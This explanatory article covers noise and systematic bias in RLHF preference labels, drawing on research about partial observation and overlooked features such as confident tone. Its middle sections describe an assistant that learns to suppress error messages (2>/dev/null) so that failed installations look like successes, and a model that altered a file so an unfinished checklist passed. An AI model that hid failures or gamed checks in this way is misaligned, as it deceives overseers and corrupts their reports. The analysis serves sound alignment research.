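# Why human preference labels are noisy: hidden information, overlooked features and fatigue

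## From a human comparison to a reward score, and what counts as an error

A preference label records which of two outputs from an AI system a person judged better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. Researchers call the people who judge the outputs annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. Here, "rater" means any of them.

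Developers train on human comparisons because nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from an answer. Where software can check the output, as in mathematics and much of programming, they can train on the results of the check instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that no program can verify a short story's creativity, pace or plot. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still paying human specialists to label data, despite having access to the strongest models.

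Raters make mistakes, change their minds and disagree with one another. How much this harms the finished system depends mostly on whether the mistakes tend in the same direction.

### How a choice becomes a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's version of the procedure, used for a variant of GPT-3 called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors read prompts, most of them written by customers, and ranked between four and nine outputs for each. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Anthropic's raters had a simpler job in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind the public dataset HH-RLHF. They chatted with a model, chose between two replies at each turn and continued from there. They could also mark how strongly they preferred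 the chosen reply, but Anthropic dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally weighted choices.

The developer then fits a reward model to the choices. This is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. To get from choices to numbers, both companies relied on the Bradley–Terry model, which is the assumption that the chance of preferring one output is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Writing s(A) and s(B) for the scores:

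P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times out of 100. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction, since the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives about 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer the score gap from the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the gap that makes those choices most probable is ln(73/27), or about 1. In practice, training adjusts the network's scores one label at a time to make each label more probable. A reversed label therefore shifts the scores in the wrong direction, and the shift is largest when the model had given the correct label a high probability.

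In the last step, the system writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both companies subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. People see few of these answers. If the reward model overrates some feature, the system can get higher scores by producing more of it without its answers improving. Anthropic warned of this problem.

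### When a label is wrong

To call a label wrong is to claim that there is something it ought to have matched.

Some comparisons have a correct label. If the prompt asks for a sum and only one output has the right total, a label for the other output is an error, however sure the rater felt. The flip rate is the share of labels that are the reverse of the correct one. However, Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen output only has to be better than the alternative shown, and they may both be incorrect. In that case, knowing the right total isn't enough to determine which output is preferable.

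Written guidelines can also set the standard. Wang and colleagues told raters of their multilingual data to penalise replies in the wrong language, so a label favouring an English answer to a Korean question would normally be an error. But whether a label is an error depends on the guidelines. OpenAI had its raters prioritise helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A careful rater could therefore correctly prefer a useful answer to a risky request under the first instruction and reject it under the second. Anthropic told its raters that lying isn't helpful but otherwise let them use their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful", so fewer HH-RLHF labels can be shown to be wrong under its guidelines.

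Then there are pairs on which two attentive, well-informed raters want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in human-labelled preference datasets by cause and traced the majority to factors such as an underspecified task or the style of the response. Careless slips were not the main story. The trade-off between helping and avoiding harm seems to be another cause. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed with each other 69.0% and 66.5% of the time, against 61.7% when a single overall preference had to cover both. (Narrower questions may also just be easier to answer, so the whole gap need not come from differing priorities.)

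Raters who seem to disagree about values sometimes only interpret a word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, give the example of three raters, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third actionable. These raters might agree entirely about what matters. A clearer question would resolve their disagreement, but it wouldn't resolve one between raters who want different answers.

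A label is simply wrong if it contradicts a correct answer or a guideline that decides the case. When raters legitimately differ in values, a minority label is wrong only relative to a further choice, such as deciding to serve the majority. The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish between these cases. If 27 of 100 raters choose B, the fitted gap in reward is the same whether those 27 misread the outputs or understood them and preferred B.

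### Errors that averaging removes, and errors that it keeps

For pairs that have a correct label, labeling errors can be random or systematic. Random errors are independent from one label to the next, so averaging many labels reduces them. Systematic errors shift many labels or raters in the same direction, and averaging does not reduce them.

If five raters are each wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others and equally often on every pair, their majority is wrong about 16% of the time. This is the probability that at least three of them are wrong, which is the sum of 13.2% for exactly three (10 × 0.3³ × 0.7²), 2.8% for exactly four and 0.2% for all five. With 25 such raters, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time.

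If each rater is wrong just as often, but all the errors fall on the same 30% of pairs, the majority is wrong on those pairs whether there are five raters, 25 or a thousand. This could happen if those pairs contain a false claim that nobody spots.

Real data presumably lie somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of pairs mislead everyone and independent mistakes make up the rest of each rater's 30% error rate. The majority of five raters is then wrong on about 17% of pairs, almost the same as in the purely random case. With 25 raters, the majority is still wrong on about 10% of pairs, compared with 2% in the purely random case. A developer who buys only three or five labels per pair therefore can't easily tell which situation applies.

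Most of the averaging in RLHF happens inside the reward model. Each HH-RLHF pair records the choice of only the rater who was in that conversation, but the network fits thousands of similar pairs together, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Anthropic relied on a similar effect when it did little to validate individual labels and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for it. This is a reasonable approach to random errors, but it doesn't correct a bias that raters share. The crowd was also small. At an early stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so one prolific rater who favored long answers could skew thousands of labels.

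According to Ghafouri and colleagues, disagreement can be treated as random error only if raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable, and the interface doesn't distort those views. They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, and found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that the errors of inconsistent raters can lean in one direction, though part of the difference may come from the scale itself, since a rater who puts nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

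### Why agreement is not accuracy

Establishing correct labels takes a lot of work, so dataset papers usually report inter-rater agreement instead, which is how often different raters give an item the same label. Inferring accuracy from agreement requires the same assumption of independence.

For HH-RLHF the reported figure is about 63%, measured on some 320 examples. It is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, not between one crowdworker and another. If two raters are each right with probability a and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

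a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63

and a is about 0.75. (The equation has a second solution, 0.25, for raters who do worse than a coin.) An accuracy of 75% sounds tolerable. But it assumes that researchers and crowdworkers are equally good. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would be right only about 66% of the time.

Shared errors distort the estimate more. If one pair in five misleads both raters and they judge the rest independently, agreement of 63% corresponds to an accuracy of about 51%, barely better than guessing. Without any assumption about how the errors relate, we know only that exactly one rater is right whenever they differ, so their average accuracy could be anything from 18.5% to 81.5%.

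Many developers now use language models in place of human raters, and these judges can agree closely while sharing a bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language models agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with humans about 70% of the time. All three models favoured the second response, while humans chose it almost exactly half the time. This position bias may explain only part of the extra agreement between the models, but any agreement it adds is unrelated to the quality of the responses.

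Published agreement figures for human raters vary widely, partly because they measure different things. InstructGPT's training raters agreed 72.6% of the time. Other papers report kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, 63% agreement is a kappa of only 0.26.

Cleaning the labels also raises measured agreement considerably. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness rose from a weighted kappa of 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, but that figure covers only the labels left after filtering. They collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded comparisons on which even those three were far apart.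 This filtering removes honest differences of opinion as well as careless labels, and it cannot catch a pair on which every rater missed the same flaw.

Labels look noisier in less filtered data. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, on a scale that allowed ties. Jha then kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 9.2% of these, both crowdworkers preferred one response and both experts preferred the other. If such a pair has a correct label, two people agreed on the wrong one, so a unanimous pair of raters can be wrong fairly often. These reversals alone don't establish a shared bias, because independent raters who were each right about 82% of the time in a forced choice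 would produce them at roughly the same rate.

Replacing the experts' labels with the crowd's did not change the ranking of the six models in MultiPref, because most of the differences cancelled out across thousands of pairs. Jha warns against relying on this result, since he estimates that the same swap would almost certainly reorder a ranking of 20 models. He also expects the differences to harm reward models more than rankings, because reward models train on the individual labels, but he did not test this.

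### Where the errors come from

Under partial observation, the rater sees only part of what determines the output's value. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, gives an example from early work at OpenAI, in which raters watched flat video and could not judge depth. Everyone who uses the same interface misses the same information, so these errors tend to be systematic.

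A non-salient feature is one the rater can see, or could find with a click, but may easily overlook. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Only some raters will catch such a flaw, and every miss favours the output that looks better than it is.

Raters may also contradict themselves over time because of fatigue or label drift. Fatigue is a decline in care or accuracy caused by sustained work, while label drift is a change in the standard a rater applies, which can happen without fatigue. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose the same side again in only 68% of 75 comparisons repeated after three days, but that gap is too short to distinguish fatigue or drift from indecision. Kaufmann and colleagues expected fatigue to degrade preference labels but knew of no study that had measured it in reinforcement learning,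 and they turned to research on surveys for evidence.

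## The hidden error message: judging work that is only partly visible

In OpenAI's early work, raters compared short video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp an object, but they could not judge depth. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) shows how the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The raters' labels therefore rewarded this pose as well as real grasps.

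OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the raters judge depth. That was possible because the engineers knew what the picture lacked. When assistants use software tools, raters can't see much more of what matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing the web content the model read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such feedback. They expected the problem to grow as tasks became more complex, because some of the work happens in the background and checking all of it takes too long. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist passed as complete.

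### A failed installation that leaves no trace

Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example. An assistant has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The assistant enters commands, and the rater sees only the log these commands produce.

Once the drivers are installed, the assistant can stop or try to install CUDA. With ordinary logging, the log records either a success or an error. If the assistant adds `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages, a successful installation still appears in the log but a failed one does not.

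In the example, everything the rater cares about has a numerical value. Working drivers add 1 and working CUDA adds another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, which is 1 in the paper's main experiments.

| What happened after the drivers went in | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers installed, CUDA installed | 11 |
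| The assistant stopped | Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA failed with ordinary logging | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed with errors suppressed | Drivers installed | −5 |

Stopping early and hiding a failure produce the same log, so a rater who sees it has to guess which of them happened.

### From the rater's guess to the learned score

The formal model starts from a sequence of states, meaning everything that actually happened on the computer. Each state produces an observation, here a line in the log or the absence of one. The rater forms a belief from the observations, which is a probability for each sequence of states that could have produced them. The rater values the log at the average true value of those sequences, weighted by the belief. The rater's choice between two logs follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true values.

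Let p_H be the probability, in the rater's mind, that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure. The value of this silent log to the rater is

p_H × (−5) + (1 − p_H) × 1 = 1 − 6p_H

A rater who finds both explanations equally likely values the silent log at −2 and knows that a log with a visible error is worth −4. The difference is 2, so the rater prefers the silent log about 88% of the time. If both logs came from failed installations, a rater who knew this would compare −5 for the silent log with −4 for the other, and would choose the silent log only about 27% of the time.

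A rater prefers the silent log to the honest error when 1 − 6p_H is greater than −4, that is, when p_H is below 5/6. Even a rater who is 80% sure that the assistant is hiding a failure values the log at −3.8, slightly above the honest error's −4, because of the 20% chance that the assistant harmlessly stopped. If the penalty for hiding is r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), which falls to one half when r is 5.

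Standard RLHF treats each label as a judgement of what happened, but the rater judged what they inferred from the log. With enough labels, the reward model gives every sequence of states the value a rater would infer from its log. Lang and colleagues call this value G_obs and the true value G. Averaging G over the sequences produced by a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) gives J, which measures how good the work is. Training instead maximises J_obs, the same average of G_obs, which measures how good the work looks.

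Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that p_H is 0.5. With ordinary logging, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and its apparent value is the same because the log shows everything that happened. With errors suppressed, the true value falls to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but the apparent value rises to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to suppress errors.

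The rater in this example reads every line, never gets tired and weighs the possibilities correctly, which Lang and colleagues describe as an optimistic assumption about people. They also assume unlimited comparisons, so the result is what RLHF converges to once random error has averaged out. Additional labels only make the reward model a more exact record of how the logs look. Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem either. Two raters who each choose the silent log 88% of the time agree on about 79% of comparisons, which is more than InstructGPT's raters did. Reading more carefully could help a rater catch an overlooked factual error in an answer, but it can't recover a deleted error message.

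Lang and colleagues show that raters can't always protect themselves by using a different rule, such as marking down every silent log. In their counterexample, a system chooses between three actions, a, b and c. The outcomes of b and c look identical to the raters. Action c is the best choice, but it occasionally produces the outcome of a instead, and neither way of ranking the two visible outcomes leads the system to prefer it. If the raters rank the shared outcome of b and c higher, the system picks b, which produces that outcome every time. If they rank a's outcome higher, it picks a.

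### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error for each sequence of states:

Overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

When p_H is 0.5, a hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2 to the rater, so its overestimation error is 3. An assistant that suppresses errors fails half the time, so its average overestimation error is 1.5. The rater underestimates an assistant that stops after the drivers. Its work is worth 1 but looks like −2, because the rater suspects a failure that never happened.

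A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. Suppressing error messages is an example. The definition requires only that the policy creates false beliefs and looks better as a result, not that it intends to deceive.

Overjustification combines a lower average underestimation error with a lower J. The rater gets a more accurate picture, but the work gets worse as a result. The paper compares this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan what comes next.

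Overjustification appears in the CUDA example if the installation succeeds only one time in ten. The assistant should then stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But if the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure (p_H = 0.9), stopping appears to be worth 1 − 6 × 0.9 = −4.4. An attempt with ordinary logging is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the error message shows that the assistant hid nothing. A more trusting rater wouldn't solve this, because RLHF goes back to favouring error suppression if p_H drops below 5/6. No value of p_H leads RLHF to teach the assistant to stop.

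In another example from the paper, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the default log shows only errors, so it doesn't mention NumPy if the installation succeeds. The assistant can prove its success with a verbose log, but the rater dislikes reading it. Under the paper's formulas, a success with the default log adds 5, a failure subtracts 1, and a success with the verbose log adds 4. If the installation works half the time, the best policy is to attempt it with the default log, but RLHF never selects that policy. If the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a log with no mention of NumPy means success, the assistant does better by skipping NumPy and getting credit for it anyway. Below 30%, it installs NumPy with the verbose log.

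### Why at least one of them must appear

The main theorem of Lang and colleagues assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that only looks best (by J_obs but not by J) with one that is truly best (by J but not by J_obs). The policy that only looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one.

The proof is short. For any sequence of states, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over everything a policy leads to gives

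average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow too, which means that overestimation rises or underestimation falls. It is deceptive inflation if overestimation and J_obs both rise, and overjustification if underestimation and J both fall.

The numbers above follow this pattern. When CUDA installs half the time, J_obs − J rises from 0 to 1.5, entirely through overestimation. When CUDA installs one time in ten, it rises from −5.4 to 0, entirely because the rater stops underestimating.

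This argument holds whatever the rater believes, so it covers both gullible and paranoid raters. It also doesn't require perfect optimisation, and real training may stop well short of the optimum because it penalises moving too far from the starting model. A lemma in the paper's appendix applies the same reasoning to any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse.

However, the theorem does not show how large the loss is. Its two categories are also broader than their names suggest. If the rater is trusting, for example, skipping NumPy counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, even though the assistant has not justified anything to anyone. It counts as overjustification because the rater no longer underestimates a quiet installation.

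Lang and colleagues checked the predictions by training reward models on the choices of a simulated rater. They varied the rater's belief and the size of the penalties. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example it matched the prediction in all but four cases. These are tests of the mathematics, and no human took part in them. (Experiments with real people, as Lang and Forré note, have found that raters short of time or expertise overrate a model's work, but that is a different handicap from a missing log line.)

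### Working back from the belief

A natural way to repair standard RLHF is to treat each label as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened, rather than of what really happened. The developer would write down how likely the rater thinks each possible course of events is, given each log, and then solve for the true values that best explain the rater's choices.

This works in the NumPy example. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means a successful installation, and the labels imply that this log is worth 0.5 more than stopping after Python. If a 10% chance of success is worth 0.5, success must be worth 5. The developer also needs the value of stopping after Python, which no log shows unambiguously. The developer can calculate it from the other logs, because the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its states, and those logs contain enough information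 about the states.

In the CUDA example, the same method can't determine the value of success with and without error suppression separately. Both produce the same log, so the labels reveal only their average value. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely and both are really worth 10. The labels would be identical if success with suppression were worth 20 and success with ordinary logging were worth nothing. A system that learned the second pair of values would suppress errors, even though the developer had modelled the rater perfectly.

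Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ. B is a table of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of states. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the true values that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. im Γ contains the changes that some assignment of values to individual states could produce. If the two sets share only the zero change, the choices determine the true values up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Otherwise, more than one set of values fits the choices, even with infinitely many labels.

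They tried the repair on the simulated rater in four settings, with r = 1:

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Attempts CUDA with ordinary logging | Stops after the drivers (best) |
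| NumPy, 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Installs with a verbose log | Installs quietly (best) |

Standard RLHF missed the best policy every time, and the repaired version found it in three of four settings. But the ambiguity was present in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck, so the theory explains only the two NumPy successes. They also construct a case in which values that fit the labels perfectly lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF would.

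### What if nobody knows the belief?

The repair requires a table of the rater's beliefs, which no developer has. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the table causes only a small error in the inferred values. But a small error can still change which policy the system prefers if the competing policies are close in value. Suppose the developer in the NumPy example assumed a belief of 20% when the rater's actual belief was 10%. The inferred value of a quiet success would fall from 5 to 2.5. A success with a verbose log is worth 4, so the system would go back to verbose logging.

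People also probably don't hold such beliefs, since nobody who reads a log assigns a probability to every possible history of the computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. In their model, the rater likes or dislikes each feature to some degree and judges a clip by the features that seem present. A developer who knows that a rater mistook the robot's pose for a grasp can infer from the praise that the rater values grasping. The developer can then reward actual grasps instead of the pose during training.

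The rater can be wrong about every clip and still provide enough information, as long as their beliefs vary enough from clip to clip. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the feature combinations that the rater infers from different observations. Suppose that whenever raters think the hand has grasped the ball, they also think it has lifted the ball. Their feedback then shows only the combined value of grasping and lifting, which isn't enough to score a grasp without a lift.

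Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the developer's model match the rater's. A different model will do if it is complete and can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the rater's own model allows. In their version of the robot hand example, the hand moves around a two-by-two grid and earns a reward for pressing a button when directly over it. The rater sees the grid only from below, so some positions look the same. Knowing that only pressing can earn a reward isn't enough for the developer to determine the true values, because a press in one position could be worth +1 and a press in its mirror image −1, and the two would cancel in everything the rater reports. The ambiguity disappears once the developer also assumes that mirrored and rotated scenes have equal value.

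The extra information in that example comes from an assumption about what people care about, and a wrong assumption would presumably give wrong values. Lang and Forré suggest that foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind current AI systems, could supply the features. They call this proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical. It also mostly assumes that raters can report an exact value for each observation, which provides much more information than a choice between two.

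### What raters think the system can do

So far, the rater's belief has stayed the same whatever the assistant does. Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows the policy exactly, understands the environment and updates by the rules of probability. For this rater, J_obs equals J and the problem disappears. If the assistant always suppresses errors after trying to install CUDA, the rater knows that a silent log means failure and values it at −5. The rater therefore values the policy at 3.0, its true value. Such a rater could even give correct feedback on average without looking at the log, by working out how well the policy does.

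Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and training makes them harder to meet because it keeps changing the policy. Suppose suspicious raters teach the assistant to log its errors. If they then become less suspicious because hidden failures are rare, the assistant could again get higher ratings by suppressing errors.

Even raters who see a whole clip may have to guess how well the system will perform after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road. But if the car drives badly, training on that label could send it over the edge.

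In Dandekar and colleagues' model, a rater judges an action by how good it would be if the system went on to act as well as the rater expects. The ideal belief about how well the system will act is the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available comparisons. The researchers prove that if a rater with another belief misjudges the value of an action by at most δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on a reward that comes one step later. For γ = 0.9 the limit is 10δ, so it can be quite loose. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and make no random errors, and that the policy follows every preference.

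They then simulated an agent crossing a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. Some of the agent's moves were random, at a rate it could not control, and the simulated rater assumed a value for that rate. When no moves were random, the agent scored 7.92 on average if the rater correctly assumed none were, and 3.47 if the rater assumed a rate of 50%. When the true rate was 50%, the agent scored −7.36 if the rater assumed the correct rate and −8.45 if the rater assumed no random moves. The correct assumption gave the best score at three of the four rates tested. The exception was 10%, where the agent scored 1.47 under the correct assumption and 3.11 when the rater assumed no random moves.

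Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect real raters. They recruited 259 people to compare pairs of simulated driving clips, one faster and one more cautious. All the clips showed legal driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. The people who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

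The evidence is fairly limited. Quality checks left only 146 people, of whom the analysis used 46 per group, and it counted only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, it suggests that an introductory video can push a whole group of raters in one direction, which would be a systematic error if the video misrepresents the system. Dandekar and colleagues recommend using this effect deliberately, by telling raters about known limitations or showing them the system's latest behaviour during training. Similarly, a developer could warn raters that an assistant can suppress error messages. In the CUDA example with even odds of success, the warning would have to make raters more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before it changed what the assistant learned.

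## Confident tone and factual errors: features that raters see but overlook

A rater can't find an error message that has been deleted, but can read a false date in a summary and look it up. Looking it up takes much longer than noticing that the summary is well written, so a rater in a hurry may judge by the writing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much factual errors affect the scores people give and how often people notice them.

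### What an overall score leaves out

The researchers had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions for Amazon listings and answer how-to questions. They used four models of the time (MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Cohere's Command) and added the reference texts that came with the datasets, for 900 outputs in total. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants.

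One group of raters marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to opinions or abilities that a chatbot doesn't have
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article said
- self-contradiction

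A second group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

Hosking and colleagues then used Lasso regression to predict the second group's scores from the first group's marks. Lasso is a form of linear regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Each weight estimates how much the score drops when an error is present. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error had a weight of zero, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, which is too few to tell whether raters mind them.

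The weight on factual errors may be low because the second group noticed false statements but didn't mind them much, or because they didn't notice them. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. It also includes only the errors that the first group marked. If that group missed many errors, the regression treats some false answers as accurate, which would pull the weight towards zero.

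Most raters were at least paying attention. The researchers included some distractors, which were outputs the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the distractor below the other output more than 97% of the time.

Raters correctly marked the distractors as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so answering the wrong question shouldn't have made a response seem less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of the whole response, which then influences how they judge each error. Asking raters about accuracy separately therefore doesn't guarantee that they judge it independently.

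### Making answers sound more confident

If a bad impression leads raters to report errors that aren't there, a good impression might lead them to miss real ones. To test this, the researchers generated another 1,500 outputs and varied the models' instructions. Some instructions asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, and others for a cautious and uncertain one. Two more asked for either complex or very simple language. Outputs from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, replaced the reference texts. The raters didn't see the instructions.

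The instructions could also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: raters | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
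| Sound cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Use simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Use complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

With no special instruction, the raters reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. They reported them about one eleventh as often as the researchers in authoritative answers, and more than half as often in cautious answers. The authoritative answers were about twice as likely as the cautious ones to contain a factual error, but the raters reported errors in them less than a third as often. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the raters reported.

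The researchers' own figures are rough. They knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. If they divided the 300 outputs evenly, each row covers about 60, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three outputs. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims. But none of this could plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

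The raters could have caught more of these errors, since their instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 per pair of outputs and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error.

Confident answers also received higher overall scores. The correlation between rated assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues couldn't say which influenced the other. At a given quality score, Llama 2's answers were more assertive than those of the other models, while the larger Command model's were the least assertive. They treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. It's weak evidence, because the models differed in many other ways. (Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, which makes Command.)

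### How a shortcut becomes a criterion

A simple model shows how a sensible shortcut produces systematic errors. Suppose the true value of an answer is

V = a·x + b·z

where x is easy to see, such as a confident tone, and z is hard to see, such as accuracy. Both are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their average. Their correlation is ρ.

A rater who sees only x can still estimate z. If confident answers have usually been more accurate, the best estimate of z is ρ·x. Substituting this into the formula gives an estimated value of

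a·x + b·ρ·x = (a + b·ρ)·x

With a = 0.2, b = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the rater gives tone a weight of 0.7. Only 0.2 of this reflects the value of tone itself, and the other 0.5 comes from using tone as a sign of accuracy.

Given two answers, this rater always picks the more confident one. How often that is wrong depends on the correlation r between tone and true value:

r = (a + b·ρ) / √(a² + b² + 2·a·b·ρ) = 0.7 / √1.24 ≈ 0.63

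If the features are normally distributed, tone and true value rank two random answers in opposite orders with probability arccos(r)/π, or about 28%. Every rater who judges by tone alone would give these pairs the same wrong label every time.

Judging answers by their confident tone is reasonable at first, since the rater is right 72% of the time without checking anything. However, a reward model trained on these labels will learn to reward tone. If a system makes its answer one unit more confident without changing the content, the estimated value rises by 0.7 but the true value rises by only 0.2. If the extra confidence reduces accuracy by 0.3 units, the true value falls by 0.1 while the estimate still rises.

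Training can also remove the correlation between confidence and accuracy that made the shortcut useful. Once a system sounds equally confident whether or not it is right, ρ is zero and r falls to 0.2/√1.04, or about 0.20. A rater who still picks the more confident answer is then wrong about 44% of the time, which is close to chance. If ρ fell to −0.5, so that confident answers tended to be less accurate, the rater would be wrong about 61% of the time. Hosking and colleagues' authoritative and cautious answers may be an example of this reversal.

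Raters could avoid these errors by checking the facts. Suppose each rater checks a random 30% of pairs, independently of the other raters, and always labels those correctly, but goes by tone on the rest. A single label is then wrong about 20% of the time (0.7 × 28%). Adding raters and taking the majority label raises the error rate to about 24% with five raters and almost 28% with 25. On a misleading pair, the raters who didn't check all choose the wrong response, and the more raters there are, the more likely they are to outnumber those who checked.

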